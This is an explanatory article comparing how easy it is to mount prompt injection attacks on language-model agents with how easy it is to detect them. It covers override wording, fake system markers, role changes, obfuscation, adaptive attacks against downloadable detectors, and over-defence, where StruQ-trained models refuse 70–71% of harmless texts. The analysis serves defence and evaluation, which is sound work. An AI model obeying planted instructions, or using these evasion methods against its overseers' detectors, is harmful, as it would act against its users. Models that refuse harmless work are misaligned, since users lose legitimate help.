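# Prompt injection: is it easier to attack a language-model system or to detect the attack?

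## What is a prompt injection, and what does a detector do?

A prompt injection is text that makes a language-model system follow an instruction its user or operator did not authorise. It can be a line in an email, a product review, or a sentence in white text on a CV's white background. The attacker doesn't need to write code and often doesn't need access to the system, only a place to put text that the system will later read. A detector is a component that tries to spot such text by labelling each input as injected or clean. It is separate from any resistance the model itself has to unauthorised instructions.

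The weakness comes from how language models take their input. A large language model (LLM) receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the tokens that follow, one at a time. When a developer builds a translation service on an LLM, the service joins the developer's instruction ("translate this into French") to the text a customer pastes in, and the model receives both as one sequence. If the pasted text contains its own instruction, no fixed rule determines which of the two the model will follow.

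Developers have largely eliminated a similar problem in older software, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. They prevent it with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's input to the database separately from the command, so that the database can never run the input. David C warns security staff not to expect the same fix for prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He writes that an LLM does not distinguish data from instructions and that there is "only ever 'next token'", and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

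Developers do mark up the sequence, and most chat models have a separate slot for the operator's instructions, called the system prompt. But *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models of its day and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two, even when the instructions were in the system prompt and the data was in the user's message. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) attributes successful attacks to models' difficulty in telling background information from instructions, and to their lack of awareness that they should not act on instructions found in outside content. Training can plausibly help with both problems, and developers now train models for this, but a trained tendency is weaker protection than a parameterised query.

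### From an email to an action

Suppose a user asks an assistant that can read their mail and edit their calendar to summarise the morning's messages. This assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that calls tools and takes actions for a user. It calls the mail tool, which returns the text of five messages. The surrounding software appends this text, the tool output, to everything the model has read so far. One message is a garden centre's newsletter, and its last line asks any AI assistant reading it to put "buy tulips" in the calendar for Saturday. The model may next write the summary, or it may call the calendar tool, in which case the software adds the entry. The entry is harmless, but a message could trigger a bank transfer in the same way if it reached an agent that can make payments.

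The newsletter is an indirect prompt injection, one placed in content that the system reads. In a direct injection, the user types the text, usually to override the operator's system prompt. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most people assumed that the attacker and the user were the same person. They argued that once an application retrieves outside text, a stranger can affect other people's systems without having direct access to them. The attacker can plant the text on a web page or in a code repository and wait, or can send it by email. In their tests, the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser followed instructions from the open page even when the user could not see them. The researchers compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code.

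The term is not used consistently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves it for cases where a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model, which excludes direct injection. People also confuse injection with jailbreaking. In definitions by Simon Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model, while injection attacks an application and is possible only when the application joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. These definitions are reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. The tulip email would pass any safety filter because there is nothing unsafe about tulips. The problem is who is giving the order, which is much of why detection is difficult.

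### Target task and injected task

Most later work builds on a formal account by Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*. The user has a target task, made up of an instruction *s* and some data *x*. Write *f* for the model and ⊕ for joining two pieces of text. With no attack, the application returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*). The attacker has an injected task, with its own instruction *s′* and data *x′*, and can alter the user's data but not the user's instruction or the model. Some method *A* combines the three pieces the attacker has to work with:

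*x̃* = *A*(*x*, *s′*, *x′*)

The application now computes *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*), and the attack succeeds if the result accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task. In the paper's running example, a hiring manager uses an LLM to check whether an applicant has three years' experience with PyTorch, a programming library. The applicant's CV is *x*, and the injected task is to print "yes". Liu and colleagues call *x̃* compromised data; later papers such as *AgentWatcher* (2026) call it contaminated data. The five attacks that Liu and colleagues test differ only in *A*. The simplest appends the injected task to the data, and another precedes the injected task with a false statement that the original task is complete.

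The definition is a little too narrow for agents. It requires the injected task to replace the target task, but the tulip agent might well deliver its summary and edit the calendar too. It also defines an attack by its effect, while a detector usually has to classify an input before there is any effect. This leaves it unclear whether a line that the model would have ignored is still an injection. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) counts it as one, but scores detectors separately on successful and failed attacks, because a method may detect either the presence of an injection or the model's compliance with it. The broad definition at the start of this section has the same ambiguity, and in practice benchmarks count any planted instruction as an injection.

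Liu and colleagues also divided defences into prevention and detection, a division that *PIArena* (2026) still uses. Prevention aims to make the application complete the target task even when the data is contaminated, for example by fencing the data off with delimiters, repeating the user's instruction after it, or paraphrasing the data in the hope of breaking the attack. Detection only decides whether the data is contaminated, and it is easy to combine with prevention.

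### Families of detector

The oldest detectors are lists of rules. The rule-based detector in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) flags any text that matches one of its keywords or patterns, which cover phrases that override earlier instructions, attempts to extract the system prompt, invitations to play a role, and signs of encoded text. Rules are fast and cheap enough to use at scale. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes searching more than 1.2 billion web pages with 3,963 such indicators, because machine-learning detectors would have cost too much to run. However, David C advises caution about any block-list of known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

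Trained classifiers are small language models that developers fine-tune on examples of injected and clean text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which comes in versions with 22 and 86 million parameters, is a common choice. A classifier returns a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which an input counts as injected. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes classifiers as better than rules at handling paraphrased attacks, but says they often flag legitimate questions about prompt injection itself. Flagging harmless text because it contains words or formats common in attacks is called over-defence. A simpler statistical check needs no examples of attacks. It computes perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, and flags text that scores unusually high. Most injected text reads normally, and the basic version of this check missed at least 77% of attacks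 on every task in Liu and colleagues' tests.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose model prompted to act as a detector. Zhuowen Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gave two such models the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output was pushing the assistant towards anything outside that request. The score was the probability of "Yes" against "No" as the first word of the reply. Seeing the user's request gives the judge information that an ordinary classifier lacks. For example, a tool output that asks the assistant to edit the calendar is more suspicious if the user said "summarise my mail" than if they said "sort out my weekend". But a judge requires an extra model call for every input, and *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) lists cost and delay among the reasons researchers have turned to smaller models.

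Unlike rules and classifiers, which examine the text itself, known-answer detection checks how the text affects a model, relying on the model's susceptibility to injected instructions. The defender writes an instruction with a known correct result, such as repeating a random seven-character key while ignoring the text that follows, and attaches the suspect data. If the key is missing from the output, something in the data has probably overridden the instruction, so the defender treats the data as contaminated. The method outperformed the other detectors in Liu and colleagues' comparison, but attackers who know about the check have since made it less effective.

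The newest family of detectors uses the model's internal states as it processes the prompt. *AgentWatcher* describes one of them, AttentionTracker, which relies on the observation that an injected instruction draws the model's attention away from the user's task. Attention here means the numerical weights that govern how much each token influences others. Other methods use activations, the intermediate values the network computes. All of these methods need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model through an interface cannot use them.

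### Where a detector sits, and what a flag costs

Rules, classifiers and judges usually screen each tool output before it enters the agent's context. A known-answer check happens at the same point, but it involves a trial run of a model on the data. Detectors that read the target model's internal states can work only after that model has processed the prompt, though they can still block the prompt before the model generates anything. Another check in Liu and colleagues' collection runs last and tests only whether the finished response is a valid answer to the target task. Validity is easy to judge when the answer should be "spam" or "not spam", but practically impossible to judge when it should be a summary.

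*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) lists three options for handling flagged input: reject it, ask the user for clarification, or remove the suspicious portions. In the set-up of *RAISED* (2026), the software replaces the whole of a flagged tool response with a short notice that it has left data out, and the agent carries on. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a stricter arrangement in which any flag aborts the agent. Both arrangements disrupt the user's task. If a detector had caught the tulip line, a full replacement would have removed the other four emails too. Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that detection without a way to recover the clean data still ends in denial of service, so an attacker who only wants to disrupt the user's task can do so by triggering the detector. False alarms have the same effect without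 an attacker. Zhuowen Liu found that one detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a banking tool's message that a password had been updated.

### Rates and benchmarks

A detector should be judged by two rates together. The true-positive rate is the share of injected inputs that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. When Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to decide whether a text was safe to pass on to a chatbot, it stopped essentially every attack, a true-positive rate of 100%, but it also stopped between 15% and 93% of the clean texts, depending on the task. Lowering a detector's threshold for flagging an input raises both rates, so careful studies report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, often 1%. How much a given false-positive rate matters depends on the base rate, which is the share of all screened inputs that are injected.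 The base rate is presumably small in most deployments.

The attack success rate belongs to the whole system. It is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and an attack has to get past the detector and then also work on the model:

success rate per attempt = (1 − true-positive rate) × share of missed attacks that the system carries out

The true-positive rate here must be the rate for that attacker's own attacks, which may be far below the published figure. It also matters whether the rate is measured per attempt or across several attempts. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes count a case as lost if any attack from a set succeeds. Picking the best of four phrasings for each case raised their success rate by another 10%.

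A static attack comes from a fixed set, written without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is one that its author revises in response to the defence. The difference matters because, as Debenedetti and colleagues write, it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops a given attack but is not robust. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue that every defence should be tested against both kinds. When they did this, they found existing defences less successful than originally reported. Red-teaming, the authorised attempt to break a system in order to measure or improve its defences, usually means adaptive attack by people, programs or both. Detection rates from static attacks are best read as upper bounds, as Zhuowen Liu says of his own.

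Three benchmarks supply most of the static attacks in this literature. AgentDojo puts an agent into simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments and pairs ordinary user requests with attacker goals. It had 97 requests and 629 security cases at release, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations. Program code, rather than a language model, checks the environment afterwards to determine whether the user's task was completed and the attacker's goal achieved. BIPIA, from Yi and colleagues, covers five jobs (answering questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, plus summarisation) and inserts instructions for 250 attacker goals at the start, middle or end of the text. An attack's success shows in the model's response, because the model has no tools to misuse. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024)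 combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, some harmful in themselves and some meant to steal data, for 1,054 cases. Each case gives the agent a ready-made tool output containing the instruction, so it covers only the next step or two, whereas AgentDojo covers a whole task.

### Willison's objections

Five days after his first post on prompt injection, Willison (2022) argued against the proposal to screen inputs with a second model. *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* objected that the second model is vulnerable to prompt injection too. His favourite example was a text that gave the application a malicious instruction and then told the detector to report that there was no injection. This objection applies directly to LLM judges. It applies less directly to a small classifier, which only produces a score and doesn't follow instructions, though a classifier makes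 mistakes of its own.

He also foresaw over-defence. Early web forums deleted anything that looked like an HTML tag for security, so nobody could discuss HTML on them. Similarly, a translation service that filters out prompt injections could not translate his blog post about them.

Willison's last objection is that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough for security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. He allowed that 95% could be enough for some applications, and that a human check might cover the dangerous actions. The 99% argument assumes that the attacker can keep trying with little effort and without anyone noticing the failures.

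## What would it mean for attack to be easier than detection?

Willison's 99% objection counts any success as a win for the attacker, however many attempts it took. Attack can look easy by that measure but hard if the measure is the typical attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which the security firm Gray Swan invited the public to make 22 models break their operators' rules in 44 simulated jobs, either by talking to the agent or by planting text in the data it read. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) worked. But the participants also found attacks that worked on every model in every job.

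### Which attack, and which detection?

"Crafting an attack" can mean hijacking a model that has no detector, hijacking one behind a detector that the attacker knows about, or writing a single text that works on many systems. "Detecting" also has several meanings. A filter may only need to recognise a string that someone has already reported, or it may need to recognise a new one while flagging almost no clean text. Detection can also come after the attack has succeeded, as when a user notices the next morning that a strange bank transfer has taken money from their account.

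Detection is easier than attack when the defender already knows the attack's exact text. Searching for a known string takes almost no computation and rarely causes a false alarm, so an attacker who copies a published attack word for word will fail against any system that screens for it. Such screening does little to stop an attacker who rewords the text, as David C warned about block-lists.

It is harder to predict whether an attack will succeed when its string is new. If the attacker wrote it for an undefended model and the operator has since added a detector, the result depends mostly on the detector. At a 1% false-positive rate, the fifteen detectors that Zhuowen Liu tested caught between 0.5% and 82.2% of AgentDojo's attacks. If the attacker knows the detector and can revise the text until it passes, the attack is more likely to succeed.

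An attack text that works on many systems helps both attackers and defenders. The competition's organisers found groups of near-identical attacks that each worked in at least five jobs and on at least two models. One template, in which the attacker only had to swap in a different harmful request, succeeded in 58% of the jobs on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Reusing a template takes the attacker very little effort, but each use shows another near-copy to someone who may report it, and defenders then know the string.

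Whether the user notices the harm afterwards depends on what the attacker wanted. The user will probably see an unexpected calendar entry or a missing £500, but may never learn that the agent forwarded a copy of their mailbox. Late detection mostly protects other users, unless the operator can reverse the action.

For an operator deciding how far to rely on a detector, the most important case is a new text from an attacker who knows about the detector. The detector's false alarms must also be rare enough that users leave it on. Attack is easier than detection if, under these conditions, the attacker gets through within a feasible number of attempts.

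### What favours each side

An operator has to deploy a detector before knowing which attacks it will face, while an attacker can study the detector before attacking. Many detectors are free to download, some after accepting a licence, so an attacker can test attacks offline without anyone seeing the failures. An attacker can't do this with a closed model, but can practise on a different one. In the competition, attacks that broke the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses.

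Two of Anthropic's system cards, the reports on testing that it publishes with its models, suggest how much an attacker can gain by moving second. In the tests reported in the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each goal while the model operated a computer through its screen. Shade never succeeded when the model reasoned at length before acting. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger attacker optimised against Claude models. The later card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that this attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5, in the same reasoning mode, on 28.0% of single attempts and reached 78.6% within 200. Anthropic adds that the test is simplified and that real success rates would probably be lower. Even so, the 0% success rate of the first attacker was weak evidence of how the model would perform against the stronger one.

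The attacker also needs only one success and can retry with almost no effort, for example by sending another email. Anthropic points out that one text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker choosing a victim. If a thousand agents read the page, the attacker gets roughly a thousand attempts.

The defender has advantages too. The injected text has to get past the detector and also get the model to follow it, and wording that helps with one may hurt with the other. Attackers may also get little feedback. Competitors saw the agent's response immediately and could revise their attack, but someone who plants a line in a newsletter usually hears nothing when it fails. They can't tell whether a detector caught it, the model didn't follow it, or nobody asked for a summary that day. Competition results therefore overstate how well an attacker without feedback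 would do.

Repeated attempts can also expose the attacker, and the defender can update the defence in response. Every failed email leaves its full text with the defender, who can add it to the detector's training data. The attacker's advantage from moving second lasts only until the defender's next update, so it matters how quickly each side can revise.

### Passing the detector and hijacking the model

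In terms of probabilities, the earlier formula for success per attempt becomes:

P(success) = P(pass detector) × P(hijack | passed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a detector flags 90% of attacks, and the model, with no detector, follows 20% of them. The success rate is 10% multiplied by the share of missed attacks that the model follows, which may differ from the 20% average over all attacks. If forceful wording makes the model more likely to follow an attack and the detector more likely to flag it, the model will follow missed attacks less often than average. It might follow only 5% of them, for a success rate of 0.5% instead of the 2% that the average would give.

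If the attacker has a copy of the detector, they can discard every draft it flags before sending anything, which raises the first factor to nearly 1. Success per attempt is then about 5%, ten times higher, and the model's own resistance is the only protection left. An operator cannot work out this figure from separate scores for the detector and the model, so someone has to measure it by attacking the whole system.

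Anthropic reports that browser attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with its improved safeguards. If the safeguards only blocked text, and blocked strong and weak attacks equally, these figures would mean that they let through about 17% of attacks. This is a rough estimate because Anthropic's classifiers also alert the model to suspected injections, which changes how likely the model is to follow them.

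### Repeated attempts

Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, so that one failure tells the attacker nothing about the next try, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Real attempts fall short of this. Gray Swan built its standard benchmark from attacks in its competitions that had worked on several models. It then measured how often an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the chart Anthropic published when it launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The table shows the chart's figures for Opus 4.5 beside two calculations.

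| Attempts | Reported success | If attempts were independent | If only 63% of scenarios could be broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The share of cases broken is slightly below the independent curve after ten attempts and far below it after a hundred. After ten attempts, 66.4% of cases were still unbroken, and the next ninety attempts broke fewer than half of those. The rate over those ninety was roughly 0.65% per attempt, a seventh of the initial rate. The other four models on the chart also fall below the independent curve.

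One possible explanation is that the attempts are similar. If an attack fails, a near-copy will probably fail too, so a hundred attempts may contain far fewer than a hundred different ideas. Another is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios, so later attempts go to the hard ones. Whenever difficulty varies, the success rate within *k* attempts is lower than the formula gives for the average *p*.

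The last column of the table shows how well differences in difficulty between scenarios could explain the results on their own. It assumes that 37% of scenarios never break and that the rest break 7.5% of the time on each independent attempt. This matches the reported curve almost exactly, but it fits two adjustable numbers to only three points, so other mixtures could fit as well. If something like this is true, no operator faces the 4.7% rate. An operator with a breakable deployment faces a 7.5% chance of a break per attempt and a near-certain break within a hundred attempts, while against another operator's deployment all hundred could fail.

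Anthropic's browser tests show the clustering more directly. The company tried ten attack texts in each of 389 scenarios. Without safeguards and with extended reasoning, Opus 4.5 followed 6.40% of the texts. If successes had been independent, at least one text would have worked in about 48% of scenarios, but at least one worked in only 18.77%. In those scenarios, about a third of the texts worked on average. This suggests that the scenario matters a great deal, and that an attacker who has failed several times in one scenario should expect a lower chance of success there.

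The 63% is a poor estimate of the risk from a hostile email. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 has one chart for indirect injection and another that adds direct injection and jailbreaks, and the launch figures very probably come from the combined chart. For indirect injection alone, the Opus 4.6 card reports only 16.5% for Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts, over 19 scenarios and with corrected grading. The 4.7% is probably high for an ordinary first try, because the attacks had already worked on other models. On the other hand, Gray Swan drew them from an existing pool, and a dedicated attacker would write new ones for the target. Newer models have since improved on these results. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) cites 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 for Opus 5 on a newer benchmark.

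Willison concluded from the launch chart that developers should design applications on the assumption that a motivated attacker will find a way through. The formula supports him if nothing interrupts the attacker. Suppose instead that after each failed attempt there is a probability *d* that the operator notices and shuts the attacker out. The chance of succeeding before this happens, again with independent attempts, is

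*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

If each attempt has a 4.7% chance of success (*p*) and the operator never notices a failure (*d* = 0), a patient attacker always wins eventually. If the operator notices one failure in twenty, the attacker wins about half the time. If the operator notices half the failures, the attacker wins 9% of the time. Much of the value of easy retries therefore depends on whether anyone reacts to the failures, and the detector's alarm is the obvious signal to react to.

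### Rare attacks and false alarms

Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that are injected. The best AgentDojo result in Liu's comparison was 82% detection at a 1% false-positive rate. Real base rates will vary between deployments, but as an illustration, suppose one input in 1,000 is injected. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are then injected, and the detector flags 82 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean inputs, so only 82 of the 1,081 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

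In general, with base rate *b*, true-positive rate *t* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Raising the true-positive rate hardly helps. A detector that caught all 100 injections would still raise 999 false alarms, so only 9% of its alarms would be real. To make half of them real at 82% detection, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.08%. The base rate matters just as much. The share of real alarms is 45% when one input in 100 contains an injection and falls below 1% when one in 10,000 does.

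The classic source for this argument is Axelsson's 2000 paper on computer networks, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. It showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detection system. The fallacy is to read "this detector catches 82% of attacks" to mean that 82% of alarms are attacks. When far fewer are, attackers benefit, because an operator who investigates a dozen alarms and finds one attack or none may stop looking.

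False alarms interrupt a user's work. If an agent reads 20 clean tool outputs and each has a 1% chance of setting off the detector, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. This is the same repeated-attempts formula, but here it works against the defender. It again assumes independence. When Liu replayed AgentDojo's tasks, which average three and a half tool outputs each, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the clean outputs. Independent errors would have stopped roughly 70% of the tasks, but 59.8% were stopped. Repetition may explain part of the difference. A harmless message format that triggers a detector once will probably trigger it every time, so some users see no false alarms while others find the agent useless.

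Operators of older intrusion detection systems faced the same choice. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* says that acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals. Waiting gives the operator more evidence. Suppose one sender in 1,000 is hostile and sends only injected messages, while the others send only clean ones. If a sender's first message is flagged, the chance that the sender is hostile is about 8%. If the first two are both flagged, the chance is 87%, provided the detector's errors are independent.

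Retrying is therefore riskier than it looks, at least for an attacker whom the operator can recognise from one attempt to the next. An attacker who changes address each time avoids this added risk. A harmless sender, such as a garden centre whose newsletter happens to look suspicious, can also easily set off more than one alarm.

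## How far does the wording of an attack give it away?

An attacker chooses the words of an injection for their effect on the model, but a detector can examine the same words. In the bluntest injections, the attacker tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. This makes the attack more likely to work on a weak model, which would otherwise have two competing tasks and no instruction about which to drop. It also makes the attack easier to detect, because ordinary emails and web pages rarely tell the reader to disregard someone else's instructions.

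Claims of authority have the same drawback for the attacker. Developers train chat models to give the operator's instructions priority, but a weak model may identify the speaker from the text's wording instead of its source. An attacker may therefore claim to be the operator, or imitate the delimiters that software uses to mark the start of a new message. The attacker may also give the model a new role, usually a character to whom the operator's rules don't apply. A garden centre's newsletter would almost never contain a fake message marker for an innocent reason. A new role is weaker evidence of an attack, since people often ask chatbots to play a part.

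Obfuscation changes how a text is written but not what it means. The main methods are encoding the text, swapping letters or replacing them with look-alikes, and inserting invisible characters. Obfuscated text can get past a filter that searches for exact words, and it may differ from the examples developers used to train the model to refuse. However, the model still has to work out what the text means, and a weak model may fail. A long run of encoded characters can also be enough to reveal the attack, because it looks nothing like ordinary prose.

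Rules that look for these signs work well as long as attacks contain them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports testing the rules in its author's own tool on 8,276 attacks from three public collections, none of which was used to design the tool. The rules caught about 92% of attacks with an explicit override and about 99% of attempts to extract private data, which tend to contain an outside web address or an account number. They caught about 37% of injections that read like legitimate requests. On a fourth collection, the same rules caught almost nothing, so the high figures depend heavily on the source of the attacks.

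### The word "ignore"

Detectors that rely on such signs can also flag harmless text, an error called over-defence. *InjecGuard* (2024) traces this error to training, in which classifiers learn to label text "malicious" simply because it contains a word such as "ignore". In the paper's test of ProtectAI v2, a freely available classifier, the classifier put excessive attention on "ignore" in a harmless sentence and flagged the sentence.

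*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the same work, measured the problem with a test set called NotInject. Its 339 sentences each contain one, two or three words that are common in attacks, but all are harmless, so every flag is a false alarm. The accuracy of leading detectors fell to around 60%, meaning they flagged about 40% of the sentences. The paper reports that its own detector, also called PIGuard and trained to depend less on trigger words, surpassed the best existing model by 30.4%.

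False alarms tend to rise with the number of suspicious words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a general safety classifier called Granite flagged 1.8% of the NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Models trained to resist injections can also react to such words in harmless text. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested one such training method, StruQ, on a small sample of 61 harmless texts, and the resulting models refused 70–71% of them. One was an obviously harmless piece of software documentation about how to ignore differences in whitespace.

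A detector can avoid most of these false alarms by matching only exact phrases, but then it misses paraphrases. The rules in *Beyond Pattern Matching* flagged only 3 of the 339 NotInject sentences. With an added component that also recognises synonyms, the tool caught many more attacks in the collection where the rules had failed, but its false alarms rose to 13. It flagged harmless requests such as asking to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration.

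### Scoring combinations of signs

A detector might do better by considering how suspicious words are used in a sentence. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) presents a scoring system built around attempts to change which instructions the model obeys. An attempt to override instructions adds 3.6 points, imitating a system or developer marker adds 3.1, and encoding or other evasion adds 2.8. A risky instruction to use a tool adds 1.8, assigning the model a new role adds 1.2, and a harmful topic adds 0.9. Certain combinations add more points, and the score falls if the text merely discusses prompt injection.

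In one of their examples, the attacker tells the model to drop its earlier instructions and then asks for a secret word in encoded form. The prompt scores 3.6 for the override, 2.8 for the encoding and 2.0 for the combination, for a total of 8.4. A request for the next steps in breaking into a computer scores only 0.9 because, although the topic is harmful, the request doesn't try to override the model's instructions. The tulip line from the garden centre would probably score zero.

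Akinrele and Gowda added these signals to several detectors, including one based on RoBERTa. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders, small language models that developers often adapt to label text. The table shows the share of attacks that five of the detectors caught on a test set of 339 attacks and the 339 NotInject sentences. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Detector | At 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
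|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 23% | 54% | 75% |
| Word counts plus flags for suspicious phrases | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| RoBERTa | 11% | 35% | 57% |
| RoBERTa plus structural signals | 28% | 44% | 53% |
| DeBERTa | 35% | 60% | 64% |

Adding simple flags for phrases that override instructions or assign new roles made the word-count detector much worse, probably because the harmless sentences contain the same phrases, so the flags raised many of their scores above those of real attacks. The structural signals helped RoBERTa at the strictest setting and slightly hurt it at the loosest. On a larger and more conventional set of injections, they raised detection only from 10.0% to 11.8% at a 1% false positive rate, and made almost no difference at 5% or 10%.

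The best detector also changes with the threshold. Based on this table, an operator who can tolerate 10% false positives would choose plain word counts, while one who can tolerate only 1% would choose DeBERTa. TheDeBERTa choice is less reliable because its results varied widely between training runs. All of these detectors were trained on only 694 prompts, many of them jailbreaks, so the changes in ranking are more useful than the absolute rates, which are a poor guide to how a well-resourced product would perform.

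### Disguised attacks and harmless lookalikes

Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim designed *PIDS-Bench* to test detectors separately on disguised attacks and on harmless text that resembles an attack. They trained three detectors on most of a collection of 35,000 prompts: a word-count model, DeBERTa and a smaller encoder, DistilBERT. They also ran four downloaded classifiers unmodified, two built to detect injection and two built to detect malicious or unsafe text more broadly. The attacks come in six types: explicit overrides, false context, role-play, attempts to extract protected information, instructions inside tool data, and encoded attacks.

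On ordinary test data, DeBERTa reached an F1 of 0.988 and flagged only 1.2% of clean prompts. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. DeBERTa and DistilBERT both caught at least 95% of every type of attack. Explicit overrides were, if anything, the hardest type, which suggests that a classifier can also learn to detect less explicit attacks if its training data contains similar ones.

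Disguising the characters in an attack did little to hide it from these detectors. The three trained detectors caught 97–99% of 405 attacks disguised this way. ProtectAI v2, one of the downloaded classifiers, caught 91% of them, compared with 86% of the attacks in the general test. Both results are for static attacks. The three trained detectors had also seen the same kinds of disguise in training, so they might miss more attacks that use a new kind.

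The detectors did much worse on harmless text about security. Shire and Kim collected 872 such prompts from public datasets and wrote another 600. DeBERTa flagged 31% of the public prompts and 48% of the ones they wrote. A simple list of rules caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the general test, yet flagged 23% of these harmless prompts. The word-count model gave an 85% probability of being an injection to a user's request for help writing a system prompt that would resist attacks. Among the public prompts, DeBERTa flagged 59% of those that assigned a role, set up an imaginary scenario or ordered the model to run something, compared with 25% of the rest.

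Changing the threshold does not solve this, because DeBERTa gave about a third of the harmless prompts a score above 0.9, as high as it gives many attacks. The researchers tried every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or more, and the lowest false-positive rate on the public prompts still averaged 23%. These prompts are a deliberate stress test, so a cookery site would see far fewer false alarms, though a company whose staff discuss AI security all day might see similar rates.

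Extra training helped only where the new examples resembled the test. Adding 419 harmless examples in the style of the researchers' own test prompts cut DeBERTa's false-positive rate on those prompts from 48% to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts only went from 31.4% to 31.0%. A good score on NotInject may also not carry over to other kinds of text. PIGuard was trained not to rely on trigger words, yet it still raised many false alarms on AgentDojo's tool outputs. Markup can matter as well as vocabulary. In Liu's comparison, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages but 66.9% of clean tool outputs in JSON, a structured data format.

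A change of subject can also hide attacks. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial language, but only 44% of those phrased in programming terms. It also flagged about a quarter of harmless legal passages, although this rate varied a lot between training runs.

### Attacks without the usual signs

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested whether detectors catch injections that contain no override and nothing that sounds dangerous. Biswas fixed the thresholds of ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 so that each detector flagged 1% of the clean prompts in a standard collection, then added instructions to the end of emails and tables from BIPIA. Of these instructions, 150 told the model to change its output in a harmless-sounding way, such as translating it or adding emoji. ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69% of the 150,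 and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97%. On familiar jailbreak prompts, the same three detectors missed only 14%, 1% and 8% respectively.

To find the cause, Biswas independently varied whether the instruction sounded harmful and whether it stood alone or inside a document. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model gave harmful-sounding instructions an average score of 0.105 alone and 0.072 inside a document. Harmless-sounding ones scored 0.001 and 0.005. Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content and not to the structure of an injection.

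This explanation fits Prompt Guard 2 better than ProtectAI v2. When the instructions stood alone, ProtectAI v2 gave the harmless-sounding ones the higher score, 0.523 against 0.226, and inside a document it scored both kinds below 0.09. The surrounding text seems to mislead it. The same instruction scored 0.007 in 600 characters of coherent prose and 0.600 in 600 characters of meaningless padding. So the two products have different weaknesses, although neither detects that someone has planted an instruction where it doesn't belong. The evidence comes from three classifiers and one source of documents, with the instruction always at the end.

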